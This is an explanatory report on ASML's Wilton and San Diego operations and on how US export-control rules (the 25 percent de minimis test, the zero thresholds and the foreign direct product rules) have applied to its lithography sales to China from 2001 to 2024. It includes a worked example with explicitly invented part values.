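# ASML's Wilton, Connecticut Site and US Leverage over Dutch Lithography Exports

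## What ASML makes in Wilton and San Diego, and how it came to own both sites (to 2013)

ASML is a Dutch company that makes lithography machines, which use light to print circuit patterns onto silicon wafers. It sells two main kinds, the older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines and the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines that print the finest features of the most advanced chips. No other company makes EUV machines. ASML's headquarters are in Veldhoven, in the southern Netherlands, but it builds important parts of its machines in the United States. A factory in Wilton, Connecticut, makes precision optics and the mechanism that holds and moves the circuit pattern. A factory in San Diego, California, makes light sources.

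The US government wants to keep advanced lithography out of China, and these American parts and the technology behind them are part of its legal basis for controlling machines that ASML, a Dutch company, ships from the Netherlands. The extent of that control depends partly on what the two sites contribute. ASML bought Wilton in 2001 and San Diego in 2013, and US officials reviewed both purchases for national security risks. The Arizona Commerce Authority (2025) reported in November that ASML had more than 8,500 employees in the United States, nearly 20 percent of its workforce.

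### How a lithography machine works

A chipmaker coats a silicon wafer with photoresist, a chemical that reacts to light. The lithography machine projects a pattern onto the coating. The chipmaker then washes away the areas the light has softened, etches the silicon underneath, and builds up the chip layer by layer, as Works in Progress' *The world’s most complex machine* (2026) describes.

Inside the machine, a light source illuminates the reticle (also called a mask), a plate that carries the pattern at several times its final size. Projection optics collect the light from the reticle, shrink the image and focus it on the wafer, which sits on a moving stage.

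Shorter wavelengths print finer detail. The most capable DUV machines use light of 193 nanometers and put a layer of water between the lens and the wafer to sharpen the image, a method called immersion. EUV machines use light of 13.5 nanometers. Air and almost every solid material absorb light that short, so it has to travel through a vacuum and bounce off mirrors, including the reticle itself, instead of passing through lenses. To make the light, the source releases droplets of liquid tin and hits each one twice with a laser. The first pulse flattens the droplet, and the second turns it into a plasma that gives off EUV light.

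The German firm Zeiss makes the mirrors that form the image in ASML's EUV machines and the projection lenses in its DUV machines. The EUV machines also contain many smaller optical parts that measure and align things, and some of those come from Connecticut. *Tracing the Emergence of Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography*, a history from the Georgetown University research center CSET, therefore goes too far in crediting Zeiss with all of the EUV optics.

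### Wilton: the reticle stage and the measuring optics

Wilton's largest product is what ASML calls the top module of an EUV machine. The module contains the reticle stage, which holds and moves the reticle during exposure, and the reticle handler (Brunton 2023, *7 things you didn’t know about ASML’s history in Wilton, Connecticut*, published on ASML's site). Wilton ships the finished modules to Veldhoven, where ASML builds them into complete machines. Each shipment is therefore a US export, which Washington can control regardless of any claim over the finished machine.

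The stage is difficult to build because the reticle moves while the machine prints. As the machine sweeps light across the pattern, the reticle and the wafer move in opposite directions, as the Dutch precision engineering society DSPE (2020) describes. If the optics shrink the pattern four times, the reticle has to move four times as fast as the wafer. Then it has to stop and repeat the motion for the next patch of silicon, all day, for years. Any error in the reticle's position ends up in the printed circuit. Each layer also has to line up with the layers beneath it to within nanometers, an alignment that engineers call overlay.

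The vacuum in an EUV machine makes all this harder. In ASML's older machines the stages glide on a cushion of air, which would spoil a vacuum, so the EUV stages float on magnetic bearings. Suction can't hold the reticle in a vacuum either, and the stage can grip it only from behind because the light reflects off its front. Wilton designs the parts that solve these problems as well as assembling them. In a job posting titled *Mechatronics & Ceramics Engineer, Wilton*, ASML sought someone to develop the reticle stage and clamp for both of its EUV product families, and another posting for the same group described motion control finer than a nanometer. The design work matters for the legal argument because US export rules cover technology (designs and know-how) as well as physical parts.

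Wilton's optics go into a wider range of machines than the top module does. According to an ASML recruitment notice, the site's optics group makes precision components for all of the company's DUV and EUV systems. Some help the machine find the marks left by earlier layers, while others help it measure how level the wafer is or track the position of the stages. A DUV machine bound for China can therefore contain optics made in Wilton, even though it has no EUV top module.

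It is less clear how hard these optics would be to make elsewhere. ASML's *Wilton at a glance* calls Wilton the company's only in-house optical fabrication site, but ASML's manufacturing careers page calls it one of several.

Wilton is ASML's largest research and manufacturing site in the United States, and it has grown quickly. In June 2022, Area Development's *Dutch-Based ASML Expands Wilton, Connecticut, Operations* (2022) reported that the site employed over 2,000 people and that ASML had already invested $100 million in cleanrooms, laboratories and offices. By October 2023, it had more than 3,000 employees, about 1,300 of them in manufacturing, according to Brunton.

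### San Diego: lasers and tin

The San Diego site grew out of Cymer, a light-source company founded in 1986 by two college friends, Robert Akins and Richard Sandstrom. Cymer still runs as a separate business within ASML and makes the lasers for DUV machines. According to ASML's *Cymer*, these are excimer lasers, which produce deep ultraviolet light from argon fluoride or krypton fluoride gas, and their research, development and manufacturing are centered in San Diego. Their wavelength must be very steady because a lens bends different wavelengths by different amounts, so even a small drift blurs the image. An ASML internship notice describes holding the wavelength to femtometer accuracy (a femtometer is a millionth of a nanometer) at high power, with materials that can survive a fluorine-rich gas.

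San Diego's share of EUV work is less clear, because ASML's descriptions of it differ. *San Diego at a glance* describes research and manufacturing of both DUV and EUV sources at the site. The company's manufacturing page lists over 400 employees there making Cymer's DUV sources but, for EUV, only "Inline Refill Modules". The name suggests equipment that refills the tin. A visitor writing for EUV Litho in December 2019 described a new system of this type, which let the operator add solid bars of tin without depressurizing the chamber. The droplet generator had been a major cause of stoppages, so refilling it without a shutdown meant more hours of printing. Another ASML job posting describes San Diego staff assembling, testing and qualifying whole EUV source systems. The job also requires access to technology controlled under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the US rules on exporting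 civilian goods with military uses.

The laser that hits the tin comes from Trumpf, another German company. Each laser has more than 450,000 parts by Trumpf's count, according to *Supply chain geometry*, a page from an online book about the chip industry. The same page calls San Diego the only place in the world that assembles complete EUV sources. ASML's own descriptions do not go that far, so it is safer to treat the EUV source as a joint American and German product with important work done in San Diego.

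### From Perkin-Elmer to Silicon Valley Group

Wilton's lithography business is older than ASML. It began at Perkin-Elmer, an American optics company, after the US Air Force asked in the late 1960s for a better way to make microchips. Chipmakers at the time pressed the reticle, which carries the circuit pattern, directly onto the wafer. Dirt and bits of coating stuck to the reticle and ruined the chips that followed. Perkin-Elmer's engineers found a way to project the pattern with mirrors so that nothing touched the wafer. They shipped the first machine, the Micralign, to Texas Instruments in 1973 for $95,000. By Brunton's account it paid for itself within six months, and Perkin-Elmer soon became the most important lithography supplier in the world.

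The lead did not last, and by 1990 Perkin-Elmer was selling the division. The Japanese company Nikon wanted to buy it. According to Markoff (2000), *Rivals Cooperate on Chip Equipment*, in the New York Times, politicians and chip executives saw this as a threat to national security, and IBM intervened to keep the business in American hands. Silicon Valley Group (SVG), a California equipment maker, bought it. Later that year SVG introduced the Micrascan, the first "step-and-scan" machine, which used the sweeping motion that makes the reticle stage so demanding today. The machine was a technical success, but by the late 1990s SVG had only about 5 percent of the market, compared with 20 percent for ASML.

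### What ASML promised in 1999

Unlike ASML, SVG had a founding place in the American program to develop EUV. The US Department of Energy had funded the research at its national laboratories. When the money ran out, a group of chipmakers led by Intel formed a company called EUV LLC in 1997 and paid the laboratories to continue. The agreement contained a "net U.S. benefit" clause, which in essence required members to use the resulting inventions to support American manufacturing. The government would not accept the Japanese lithography makers Nikon and Canon. Intel wanted ASML to join, but some officials objected that a foreign firm would take research that taxpayers had funded. ASML joined anyway, and Photonics Online's *ASML Joins EUV-LLC Team* (1999) reported the signed contract in June of that year.

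Accounts differ on what ASML promised in return for admission. CSET, relying on trade press from 1999 and 2000, says ASML promised to build an American factory comparable in scale to its Dutch one, share the results of its European research, and buy 55 percent of the components in its future commercial EUV systems from US suppliers. Works in Progress describes a research center instead of a factory and says the 55 percent applied only to machines sold in the United States. It adds that nobody enforced the commitment.

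Under the first version, a machine for a Chinese customer would also have been more than half American by component, while under the second, ASML had no obligation for machines it sold outside the United States. CSET's version is closer to the reporting of the time, but neither work reproduces the contract, so the scope of the promise remains uncertain. The outcome is clearer. Works in Progress reports that 80 percent of ASML's spending goes to companies in Europe and the Middle East, which leaves little room for a 55 percent American share. That figure covers outside suppliers, so it would not include what ASML's own staff add in Wilton and San Diego. If ASML had met the broad version of the target, it would have been much harder for later machines to escape the de minimis rule, which applies the EAR to a foreign-made product once its controlled American content passes a set share of its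 value.

### The purchase of SVG and the 2001 review

ASML announced its offer for SVG on October 2, 2000. SVG was short of cash. It was also Intel's traditional supplier, so the purchase brought ASML a customer it badly wanted. The deal would also leave the United States without a lithography maker of its own, a prospect that had caused a furor a decade earlier. Markoff wrote that by December 2000 the fears had "all but vanished."

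The government still had to clear the deal. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of federal agencies, reviews foreign takeovers of American companies for security risks, and the president can block them. The companies withdrew their filing on January 5, 2001, to allow more time for the government's questions, and refiled on February 5. In announcing the second filing, ASML (2001) said the questions concerned Tinsley Laboratories, an SVG subsidiary that polished lenses and mirrors and did a limited amount of defense work. On March 7 the companies confirmed a further 45-day inquiry, in ASML's *ASM Lithography, Silicon Valley Group confirm CFIUS to conduct 45-day review* (2001). That period ended without a clearance, and on April 24 ASML announced in *Presidential review required for approval of the merger* (2001) that the case would go to the president,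 who had 15 days to decide.

The companies reached an agreement with CFIUS on May 3, within that period. According to ASML's *ASM Lithography and Silicon Valley Group receive CFIUS approval* (2001), ASML had six months to make a good-faith effort to sell Tinsley. If it found no buyer, it could keep the subsidiary but would have to run it under CFIUS restrictions. Tinsley's revenue in fiscal 2000 was about $17 million, roughly 2 percent of SVG's total.

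Tinsley's customers explain why such a small unit could hold up the whole takeover. *ASM Gets OK on Silicon Valley Buy* (2001) reported that Tinsley's technology had uses in missiles and spy planes. Later in May, *ASM Litho Closes Silicon Valley Group Deal* (2001) reported that the Pentagon worried that polishing methods used for spy satellites could fall into the wrong hands. An EE Times report, quoted in the online discussion *Dutch Align with US Export Controls on Some ASML Chip Tools*, put the Tinsley sale at the top of a list of requirements and called Tinsley's technology one of the major concerns, which implies that there were others. But ASML's announcement of the agreement mentions only Tinsley.

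On December 18, 2001, ASML sold Tinsley to SSG Precision Optronics, a Massachusetts company that made optics for military and space programs, but kept the part of Tinsley's work that served chipmaking equipment (ASML, 2001). The government had used its strongest power over the deal, the threat of a veto, to keep production of military mirrors under American ownership, but it let a Dutch company buy the lithography business.

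Reports differ on how much ASML paid for SVG. *ASM Gets OK on Silicon Valley Buy* put the price at $1.6 billion in May 2001, and Bruns (2001), in *ASML sells Tinsley to SSG Precision Optronics*, put it at $1.2 billion that December. The figures probably differ because ASML paid in its own shares, so the dollar value of the payment changed with its share price. ASML registered stock for the merger with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. The deal closed in May, more than seven months after it was announced, so the higher figure is probably the value at the announcement and the lower one a later value.

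The merged company expected to have about 7,500 employees, around half of them in the United States. ASML's US staff now outnumbers that entire workforce but makes up a much smaller share of the company.

### The purchase of Cymer

Cymer supplied ASML long before ASML bought it. In July 2009 it shipped ASML the first fully integrated tin-plasma EUV source (Laser Focus World, *Cymer and ASML ship first EUV source that could extend Moore's law*, 2009). The light source was the weak point of the EUV project. Early machines were too slow and broke down too often for commercial use, and ASML was struggling to pay for the fixes. In 2012 ASML sold a 23 percent stake to its three largest customers, Intel, Samsung and the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC. The money helped it buy Cymer for about $2.5 billion, in a deal announced that October, and take over development of the source.

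This time CFIUS finished its security review quickly, approving the purchase on January 3, 2013, according to MLex's *SEC Filing* (2013), less than three months after the announcement. Competition officials took longer. The Justice Department asked for more information in December 2012 and cleared the deal in April, while Japan and South Korea had yet to decide, according to *US Department of Justice clears ASML acquisition of Cymer* (2013). ASML completed the purchase in May 2013.

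## The 25 percent test and the blocked EUV sale (2018–2020)

In 2018 the Dutch government licensed ASML to sell an EUV machine to a customer in China. US officials wanted to stop the sale and examined whether the machine's American parts brought it under US law. Reuters reported that a government audit found the parts fell short of the 25 percent threshold (Alper, Sterling and Nellis, *Trump administration pressed Dutch hard to cancel China chip-equipment sale*, January 2020). The official calculation of their share of the machine's value leaves out much of what Wilton and San Diego contribute.

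### How the de minimis rule works

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces the EAR, has authority over goods in the United States and American goods anywhere in the world. A machine that ASML builds in Veldhoven fits neither category, but BIS can still claim authority over it in two main ways. The de minimis rule applies if the machine contains enough controlled US-origin content, meaning American parts or software that would need a US license for the destination. The foreign direct product rule applies if the manufacturer used certain American technology to make the machine. The second rule became important for lithography only later.

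BIS sets the content threshold at 25 percent of the product's value for most destinations, including China, and at 10 percent for a few others, such as Iran and North Korea. The EAR cover a product only if its content exceeds the threshold. But under BIS's *De minimis Rules Guidelines*, any amount of American military or satellite content is enough if the product is going to China.

To calculate a product's American share under BIS's *Supplement No. 2 to Part 734*, the exporter classifies every American part and counts only those that would need a license if shipped to China by themselves. The exporter considers the rules for the country as a whole and ignores those aimed at particular customers or uses. So if the US government blacklists a Chinese chipmaker, the American share of a machine bound for that chipmaker does not go up.

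To count, a part also has to be essential to the machine, normally be included with it, and ship with it to the customer. Technology and source code used to design or produce the machine do not count. This is a large exclusion for ASML because Wilton adds to the American share only through the hardware it sends to Veldhoven, not through its design work on the reticle stage.

Next, the exporter values the parts that count, usually at the price the foreign manufacturer paid. But ASML owns both American sites, so it sets the price of their parts. If related companies trade at a price below the market level, BIS requires the exporter to use what an unrelated customer would pay. An EUV top module has no obvious unrelated customer, since no other company makes EUV machines. When there is no market price, BIS accepts another reliable method, such as calculating a value from production and distribution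 costs.

The last step is a division:

*Controlled US-origin content (%) = value of the controlled American parts ÷ value of the finished machine × 100*

The exporter does all of this itself. BIS requires an advance report only for technology, so it would not routinely see the figure for a machine.

### A worked example

Reuters put the price of the machine in the Chinese sale at $150 million. At that price, the controlled American parts would have to be worth more than $37.5 million to bring the machine under the EAR. The real values of the parts are not public, so every value and license requirement in this table is fictional.

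| American part | Invented value | Needs a license for China? | Amount that counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top module (Wilton) | $18 million | Yes | $18 million |
| Measuring optics (Wilton) | $5 million | Yes | $5 million |
| Light source modules (San Diego) | $12 million | Yes | $12 million |
| Other American parts | $8 million | No | $0 |
| Total | $43 million | | $35 million |

The controlled American parts come to $35 million, or 23.3 percent of the price, so ASML could ship this machine without a US license. All American parts together make up 28.7 percent of the price, but $8 million of them are not controlled and don't count toward the 25 percent threshold.

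The result depends on how BIS classifies the parts. If BIS began to require a license for the other American parts, the full $43 million would count and the machine would exceed the threshold with the same parts inside. If the top module did not need a license, the share would fall to 11.3 percent.

The share also depends on the prices used. If an auditor decided that an unrelated buyer would pay $21 million for the top module instead of $18 million, the share would rise to 25.3 percent, just enough for US jurisdiction. A lower price for the whole machine would have the same effect. *ASML looks to future as focus falls on China-US tension* (2020), from the trade site Optics.org, reported that ASML earned €2.8 billion from 26 EUV machines in 2019, or about €108 million (roughly $120 million) each. At that price, the original $35 million of parts would make up 29 percent.

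### The license that expired

ASML needed a Dutch license because EUV machines are on the control list of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a voluntary agreement among 42 countries on exports with both civilian and military uses. China is not a member, and each member government makes its own licensing decisions. ASML has never named the Chinese customer, but press reports identified it as SMIC, China's largest chipmaker. NL Times' *U.S. pressured Dutch PM, gov't to stop sale of ASML chip machine* (2020) cites one such report by the Dutch broadcaster NOS. *U.S. Semiconductor Exports to China* (Khan, 2020) also treats SMIC as the buyer.

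Two people told Reuters that the Commerce Department had audited the EUV machine, but only one described the result. The finding that the machine was below 25 percent therefore rests on a single anonymous source, and Reuters gave no exact figure. The US officials' next steps make the finding more believable. If the machine had been over the threshold, they could have required a US license and denied it. Instead, they spent months trying to persuade the Dutch government to stop the sale.

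US and Dutch officials held at least four rounds of talks. Defense Department officials met their Dutch counterparts several times, and meetings took place at the Dutch embassy in Washington in late 2018 and January 2019. In June 2019 Secretary of State Mike Pompeo visited the Netherlands and urged Prime Minister Mark Rutte to block the sale. Rutte visited the White House on July 18, where the deputy national security advisor, Charles Kupperman, raised the matter with Dutch officials. Rutte also received an intelligence report on the possible consequences of China acquiring ASML's technology.

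By then the license had already expired, unused, on June 30, so the intelligence report cannot have caused the expiry, though it may have affected the decision about a renewal. The Dutch government would normally have considered a renewal within the next eight weeks, and its public database showed no new license in that period. Alper and colleagues concluded that the pressure appeared to have worked, which is plausible, but the Dutch government declined to discuss the case, so its reasons are not on record. Khan also mentions that ASML had a backlog and did not ship the machine while the license was valid. If it had delivered sooner, it would not have needed a renewal.

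The dispute became public in January 2020. The US ambassador, Pete Hoekstra, confirmed that Washington did not want the technology to go to China, and his Chinese counterpart, Xu Hong, warned that a refusal might have consequences. The Dutch business newspaper Het Financieele Dagblad reported that nearly every party in the Dutch parliament agreed that the Netherlands should decide for itself. Arne Weverling, a member of Rutte's party, said the minister did not need ambassadors for that decision.

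ASML had applied for a new license. Its chief executive, Peter Wennink, said the wait surprised him but would have "zero impact" on the company's finances, because other customers would take the machines. In September 2020 a parliamentary committee asked about the status of the application. The trade minister, Kaag (2020), answered in a confidential annex open only to members of parliament. In June 2026 ASML still said it had never shipped an EUV machine to China, according to Malay Mail (2026).

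The American factories therefore did not give Washington jurisdiction over the finished EUV machine. The sale stopped because the Netherlands did not renew the license. Washington might have had more success threatening to withhold the top modules that Wilton exports to Veldhoven, but the Reuters account does not mention any such threat.

ASML also sometimes went along with US restrictions for reasons unrelated to the parts in its machines. In 2018 BIS blacklisted Fujian Jinhua, a Chinese memory chipmaker, over the alleged theft of trade secrets. Engineers from American equipment companies left its new factory, and ASML's engineers soon left too. Khan suggests that ASML may have seen little point in staying, because a lithography machine is of little use without the tools for other chipmaking steps, and the American companies supplied many of those tools.

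### Why DUV machines kept shipping

The 25 percent test mattered even less for DUV machines. An exporter needs to do the calculation only if the finished product would need a US license for its destination, and in 2020 even the best immersion DUV machines were not on the US control list for China.

Immersion machines fell outside the export control list because of the formula it used to calculate the smallest feature a machine could print. The list covered machines for which the result was 45 nanometers or less. The formula multiplied the wavelength of the light by 0.35 and divided by the numerical aperture, a measure of how wide a cone of light the lens can gather. Khan explains that the best immersion machines used 193-nanometer light and had a numerical aperture of 1.35, which gives 50 nanometers. In practice, chipmakers could use the same machines to make much finer chips, down to the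 generation that the industry calls 7 nanometers.

In September 2020, the US government told American equipment makers that they needed a license to supply SMIC because the company sold chips to the Chinese military. This restricted a customer, so it did not change the de minimis calculation for ASML. The following month, Wennink told investors that ASML could continue to ship DUV machines from the Netherlands, as Caixin Global's *Chip Equipment Giant ASML Says Some Sales to China Don't Require US* (2020) reported. ASML did need a license for parts and machines it sent to such customers directly from the United States.

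### How American are the machines?

No percentage for the American share of any ASML machine appears to be public. The closest figure is an upper limit from the reported audit, under which controlled American parts were worth no more than $37.5 million in a $150 million EUV machine. The total American share could have been higher, because the count excluded parts that needed no license. *ASML looks to future as focus falls on China-US tension* reports that the "vast majority" of EUV parts come from Europe, but it gives no figure, and a large number of parts is not necessarily a large share of the value. The 55 percent that ASML reportedly promised to buy from American suppliers in 1999 was a target, so it does not show the actual share.

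No audit has been reported for DUV machines. ASML has described itself as a European company "with limited US technology in our systems." SemiAnalysis' *The Gaps In The New China Lithography* disputes this because Cymer engineers the light sources in San Diego and American engineers develop software that chipmakers need to run the machines. The objection to ASML's description is fair, but it does little to show that a machine would exceed 25 percent, because engineering work does not count toward the total and software counts only if it comes with the machine. The objection would carry more weight under a rule based on the use of American technology.

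### Proposals to lower the threshold

By late 2019 the Commerce Department was considering a lower threshold, mainly because of Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company. The department had blacklisted Huawei in May, but foreign companies could still sell it many products with some American content. Reuters' *US weighs new regulations to further restrict Huawei suppliers* (2019) described frustration within the government that the blacklisting had failed to cut off supplies. According to FreightWaves, the options included a 10 percent threshold and one under which any American content would count. *Trump administration moves toward blocking more sales to Huawei* reported that by January 2020 the department had drafted a 10 percent rule that applied only to exports to Huawei.

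That draft would not have affected an EUV sale to SMIC, but a 10 percent threshold for all of China might well have. It would have lowered the limit on controlled US content in a $150 million machine to $15 million, less than the value assumed for the top module alone in the example above. With a threshold of zero, one controlled component from Wilton, whatever its value, would be enough to bring the machine under US export rules.

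American businesses objected that a lower threshold would catch products that don't matter for security and encourage Huawei to buy more from suppliers outside the United States. Foreign manufacturers would have a similar incentive to replace their American parts. The plans also worried Dutch members of parliament, who asked the government in 2020 which products already needed a US license under the existing rule. In a document from the Tweede Kamer (2020), the lower house, the minister replied that the scope and complexity of the American law made it impossible to say.

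The 25 percent threshold remained the general rule for China. In 2020, BIS targeted Huawei's supplies through a separate rule that covered chips made for the company anywhere in the world using American equipment.

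## The threshold falls to zero for DUV machines (2022–2025)

In October 2023 the US government lowered the content threshold from 25 percent to zero for two of ASML's DUV machines, so that one controlled American part was enough to require a US license. The requirement lasted less than ten months for machines shipped from the Netherlands, because the Dutch government then began licensing them itself. Washington had already restricted what ASML's American employees could do in China. At the end of 2024 it also claimed authority over machines with no American parts, but exempted exporters in the Netherlands from the license requirement.

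### Limits on American staff

BIS published new rules on chips and chipmaking equipment on October 7, 2022. Some applied to people instead of goods. "US persons" (citizens, green card holders, American companies and anyone in the United States) now needed a license to ship or service equipment for advanced chip production in China, regardless of the equipment's American content. For logic chips, such as processors, "advanced" covered roughly the 14- and 16-nanometer generations and anything finer. ASML could still send a Dutch engineer to repair a Dutch machine in an advanced Chinese factory, but an American colleague needed a license to do the same job.

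Within days, ASML's US managers emailed staff, ordering employees in the United States to stop serving all customers in China "until further notice" while the company worked out which factories the rules covered, TechCentral reported. The order included foreign nationals living in the United States, according to eeNews Europe's *Chip war turns to personnel*. The American toolmakers Applied Materials, KLA and Lam Research pulled employees out of China's top memory chipmaker.

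On October 19, Wennink, ASML's chief executive, put the total indirect effect of the US measures at about 5 percent of the company's order backlog (BNN Bloomberg 2022). Part of that effect probably came from the restrictions on other toolmakers' sales, since a factory that can't buy American equipment has less use for a lithography machine.

Companies complained that no US ally had placed similar limits on its own citizens. In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) exempted individual Americans who work for companies based in the United States or closely allied countries, including the Netherlands. The bureau wanted to avoid discouraging those companies from hiring Americans. The exemption covers only individuals, so ASML's American subsidiaries still have to check their own activities against the rules.

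### The gap between the Dutch and US limits

The Dutch government (2023) announced its own DUV controls in *Government publishes additional export measures for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment*. The controls, which did not single out China, required exporters to obtain a national license from September 1, 2023, for immersion machines with an overlay of 1.5 nanometers or less. This covered ASML's NXT:2000i and later models.

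Both governments sorted machines by overlay because a technique called multipatterning depends on it. An immersion machine can't print the finest features of a 7-nanometer chip in one exposure, so the chipmaker divides the pattern among several exposures and lines each one up with the last. A machine with poor overlay can't do this reliably. The limits use a measure called dedicated chuck overlay, which compares layers printed on the same machine.

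The US set its limit at 2.4 nanometers. Two older ASML models, the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i, fell between the US and Dutch limits. Bits&Chips' *New US export restrictions sideline Dutch government* (2023) gave the overlay of one version, the NXT:1980Di, as 1.6 nanometers or less, so it may have fallen outside the Dutch controls by only a tenth of a nanometer.

The US rules came shortly after Huawei launched a phone that reportedly contained a Chinese-made 7-nanometer chip. The phone may have added to the pressure for tighter controls, but it can't have started the effort, because Bits&Chips noted reports from as early as June 2023 that Washington was preparing to go further than the Dutch.

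### Why one American part became enough

The US change, in section 734.4(a)(3) of the EAR, took effect on November 17, 2023. It removed the minimum American content for equipment in category 3B001.f.1.b.2.b of the US control list, which covered DUV machines with an overlay above 1.5 and up to 2.4 nanometers. The zero threshold applied only if the customer would use the machine to develop or produce advanced logic chips. It did not apply if the country that first exported the machine had put it on its own control list.

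The 25 percent rule applied to a DUV machine worth $50 million (an illustrative price) only if it contained more than $12.5 million of controlled American parts. Under the new rule, a single controlled part worth $1,000 was enough. ASML would now have to replace every controlled American part, rather than only some, to escape US jurisdiction.

The part must still be controlled, but the US control list generally covers both a listed machine and the components specially designed for it. When BIS added these DUV machines to the list, it therefore also made their American components more likely to count as controlled.

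Wilton's optics and San Diego's lasers probably both contain such a component. BIS did not publish a list of the parts it relied on. The Star's *Dutch government retakes export control over two ASML tools from US* (2024) says only that Washington based its claim on "some U.S. parts." ASML said it complied with the US rules, which suggests it did not think it could show that the machines contained no controlled American content.

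The zero threshold did not apply to ASML's more capable DUV machines, the NXT:2000i and its successors, which stayed under the 25 percent rule because the Dutch already required licenses for them. BIS said it saw no need to add its own controls where the exporting country had equivalent ones. It noted that Japan had listed similar equipment in July 2023, which exempted Japanese exporters. The Netherlands could get the same exemption by extending its own list.

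The immediate commercial effect was small. Wennink told analysts that the NXT:1980 was now off limits for "a handful of fabs" (chip factories) but that the vast majority of ASML's Chinese customers could still buy it without a license.

### The canceled shipments

US officials also wanted to stop some of the better DUV machines from reaching China before the end of 2023. The zero threshold didn't cover these machines, and ASML had Dutch licenses to ship them until January 2024, when the new Dutch restrictions would take full effect. The officials therefore asked ASML to halt some scheduled shipments immediately, and the company canceled them, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Pushed Netherlands to Stop ASML China-Bound Chip Machines* (2024).

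A longer version of the same report, Data Center Knowledge's *US Pressured Netherlands to Block China-Bound Chip Machinery*, adds that US national security adviser Jake Sullivan called the Dutch government about the matter. Dutch officials told the Americans to contact ASML directly. The report relies on unnamed sources, who did not make clear how many machines were involved.

ASML gave a different account in its *Statement regarding partial revocation export license* (2024), published on January 1. It said the Dutch government had partly revoked a license for the NXT:2050i and NXT:2100i, affecting a small number of Chinese customers, and did not mention an American request. Both accounts could be true. It is unclear whether ASML stopped the shipments before the Dutch government revoked the license or because of the revocation. Either way, the US got what it wanted without having to show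 that the machines fell under the EAR.

### Licensing returns to The Hague

For most of 2024, ASML needed export licenses from The Hague for its better DUV machines and from Washington for the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i if they were going to advanced factories. Members of the Dutch parliament asked what this meant for the country's sovereignty.

On September 7, 2024, the Dutch government extended its own license requirement to the two older models. Exporters with existing licenses could keep using them until they expired, and officials would judge new applications case by case. The government stressed that this was "not an export ban," according to Export Compliance Daily's *Netherlands Expands Chip Equipment Controls; ASML Expects No Impact*.

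The Dutch listing met the condition for an exemption in section 734.4(a)(3). In its *Statement regarding Dutch government's updated export license requirement* (2024), ASML cited that section and said the company would now apply to the Dutch government instead of the US government for export licenses for the two models. ASML called this a technical change and expected no effect on its finances.

| Machine | Overlay | Dutch license required | US license required because of American content |
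|---|---|---|---|
| EUV | Not used as the test | Already in 2018 | Only above 25 percent |
| NXT:2000i and later | 1.5 nm or less | From September 2023 | Only above 25 percent |
| NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i | Above 1.5 and up to 2.4 nm | From September 2024 | Above zero from November 2023 to September 2024, for advanced logic production |

The US had got the Netherlands to control the machines that worried it, but had given up the power to decide individual license applications. If the Dutch government took the two models off its list, the US zero threshold would apply to them again without a new American rule. The US also kept its authority over parts that ASML ships from Wilton and San Diego, including spare parts sent directly to China, and over the activities of US persons.

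### The December 2024 rules

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) went further on December 2, 2024, when its *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* added two foreign direct product rules (FDPRs). These rules depend on the American technology, software or equipment used to make a product, not the value of its American parts. Companies had until December 31 to comply.

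One of the rules covers the most advanced chipmaking equipment, including EUV machines and the better immersion machines. It applies if the exporter knows the equipment is going to Macau or to a country under a US arms embargo, such as China.

The other FDPR targets companies that BIS has linked to advanced chip production in China and marked "Footnote 5" on its blacklist, the Entity List. The rule covers a wider range of equipment if one of these companies is a buyer, recipient or user, or if the equipment will go into something that one of them makes or orders.

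That wider range includes the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i. BIS moved machines of this class to a new category, 3B993.f.1, because chipmakers also use them for ordinary chips and it concluded that they did not justify a license requirement for all of China. The zero content threshold from 2023 still applied to them.

### How a machine without Wilton parts can fall under US law

A machine can meet the technical test in either FDPR in several ways. ASML might make it directly from controlled American technology, or use a plant or major piece of equipment that itself came from American technology. It is also enough for the machine to *contain* something made with such equipment. This last route can work through a single ordinary chip:

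1. An American company designs a tool for making chips.
2. A factory in Taiwan uses the tool to make a control chip.
3. ASML or one of its suppliers installs the chip in a lithography machine in Europe.
4. The finished machine now meets the technical test, even if every other part is European.

BIS found American tools so common in chip factories that it presumes any chip was made with at least one. If a listed machine contains a chip, the exporter must treat this as a warning sign, which BIS calls Red Flag 26, and resolve it before shipping. That would be difficult for ASML because the rule covers fabrication, packaging and testing, and the company would have to trace every chip in the machine through all three.

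The chip in this example was made outside the United States. For American chips, BIS used the de minimis rule instead. Two new provisions, sections 734.4(a)(8) and (a)(9), set the threshold at zero for equipment that contains an American chip in certain categories of the control list. They match the two FDPRs: one covers advanced equipment for embargoed countries, and the other covers equipment for Footnote 5 companies. A manufacturer therefore can't escape the controls by switching from foreign chips to American ones.

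Under these rules, the US claim over an ASML machine does not depend on Wilton, because ASML could move its reticle stage and optics work to the Netherlands and the machine would still contain chips. But Wilton's engineering, which the 25 percent calculation leaves out, may give BIS another argument under an FDPR.

### The exemption for the Netherlands

BIS exempted some machines that met these tests. Under the new equipment rule, a company can ship advanced equipment to China without a US license if it ships from one of the 33 countries listed in Supplement No. 4 to Part 742 of the EAR and neither the company nor its ultimate parent is headquartered in China or another embargoed country. The list includes the Netherlands, Germany and Japan, but not South Korea or Taiwan. Euronews (2024) reported that BIS had put ASML on an exemption list, but the legal text names countries, not companies.

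A separate exemption covers countries with equivalent controls. To qualify, a country must list the same equipment and apply the same license review policy. The Netherlands does not have to pass this test because BIS lists it by name. BIS said it listed these countries because they belong to international export control agreements and have the legal authority to control important equipment themselves.

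The exemption removes the license requirement but leaves the machines "subject to the EAR." BIS has therefore already claimed jurisdiction over them and chosen not to use it. If BIS took the Netherlands off the list of exempt countries, ASML could need US licenses even if its machines stayed the same.

Some US requirements still apply to ASML, mainly when it ships from outside the group of close allies. It would need a US license to send an NXT:1980i from such a country to a Footnote 5 company, even though its headquarters are Dutch. It would also need one to transfer a machine of this class within China to a Footnote 5 company. Moving a machine from a Chinese warehouse to the factory that originally ordered it doesn't count as a transfer.

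ASML kept its financial guidance unchanged after the announcement (Sterling, 2024, *ASML not changing guidance after new US crackdown on China chip exports*). But it warned that immersion DUV exports to the Chinese sites on the US list could fall if Dutch authorities reached a similar security assessment. The Dutch government said it shared the American concerns and was studying the rules.

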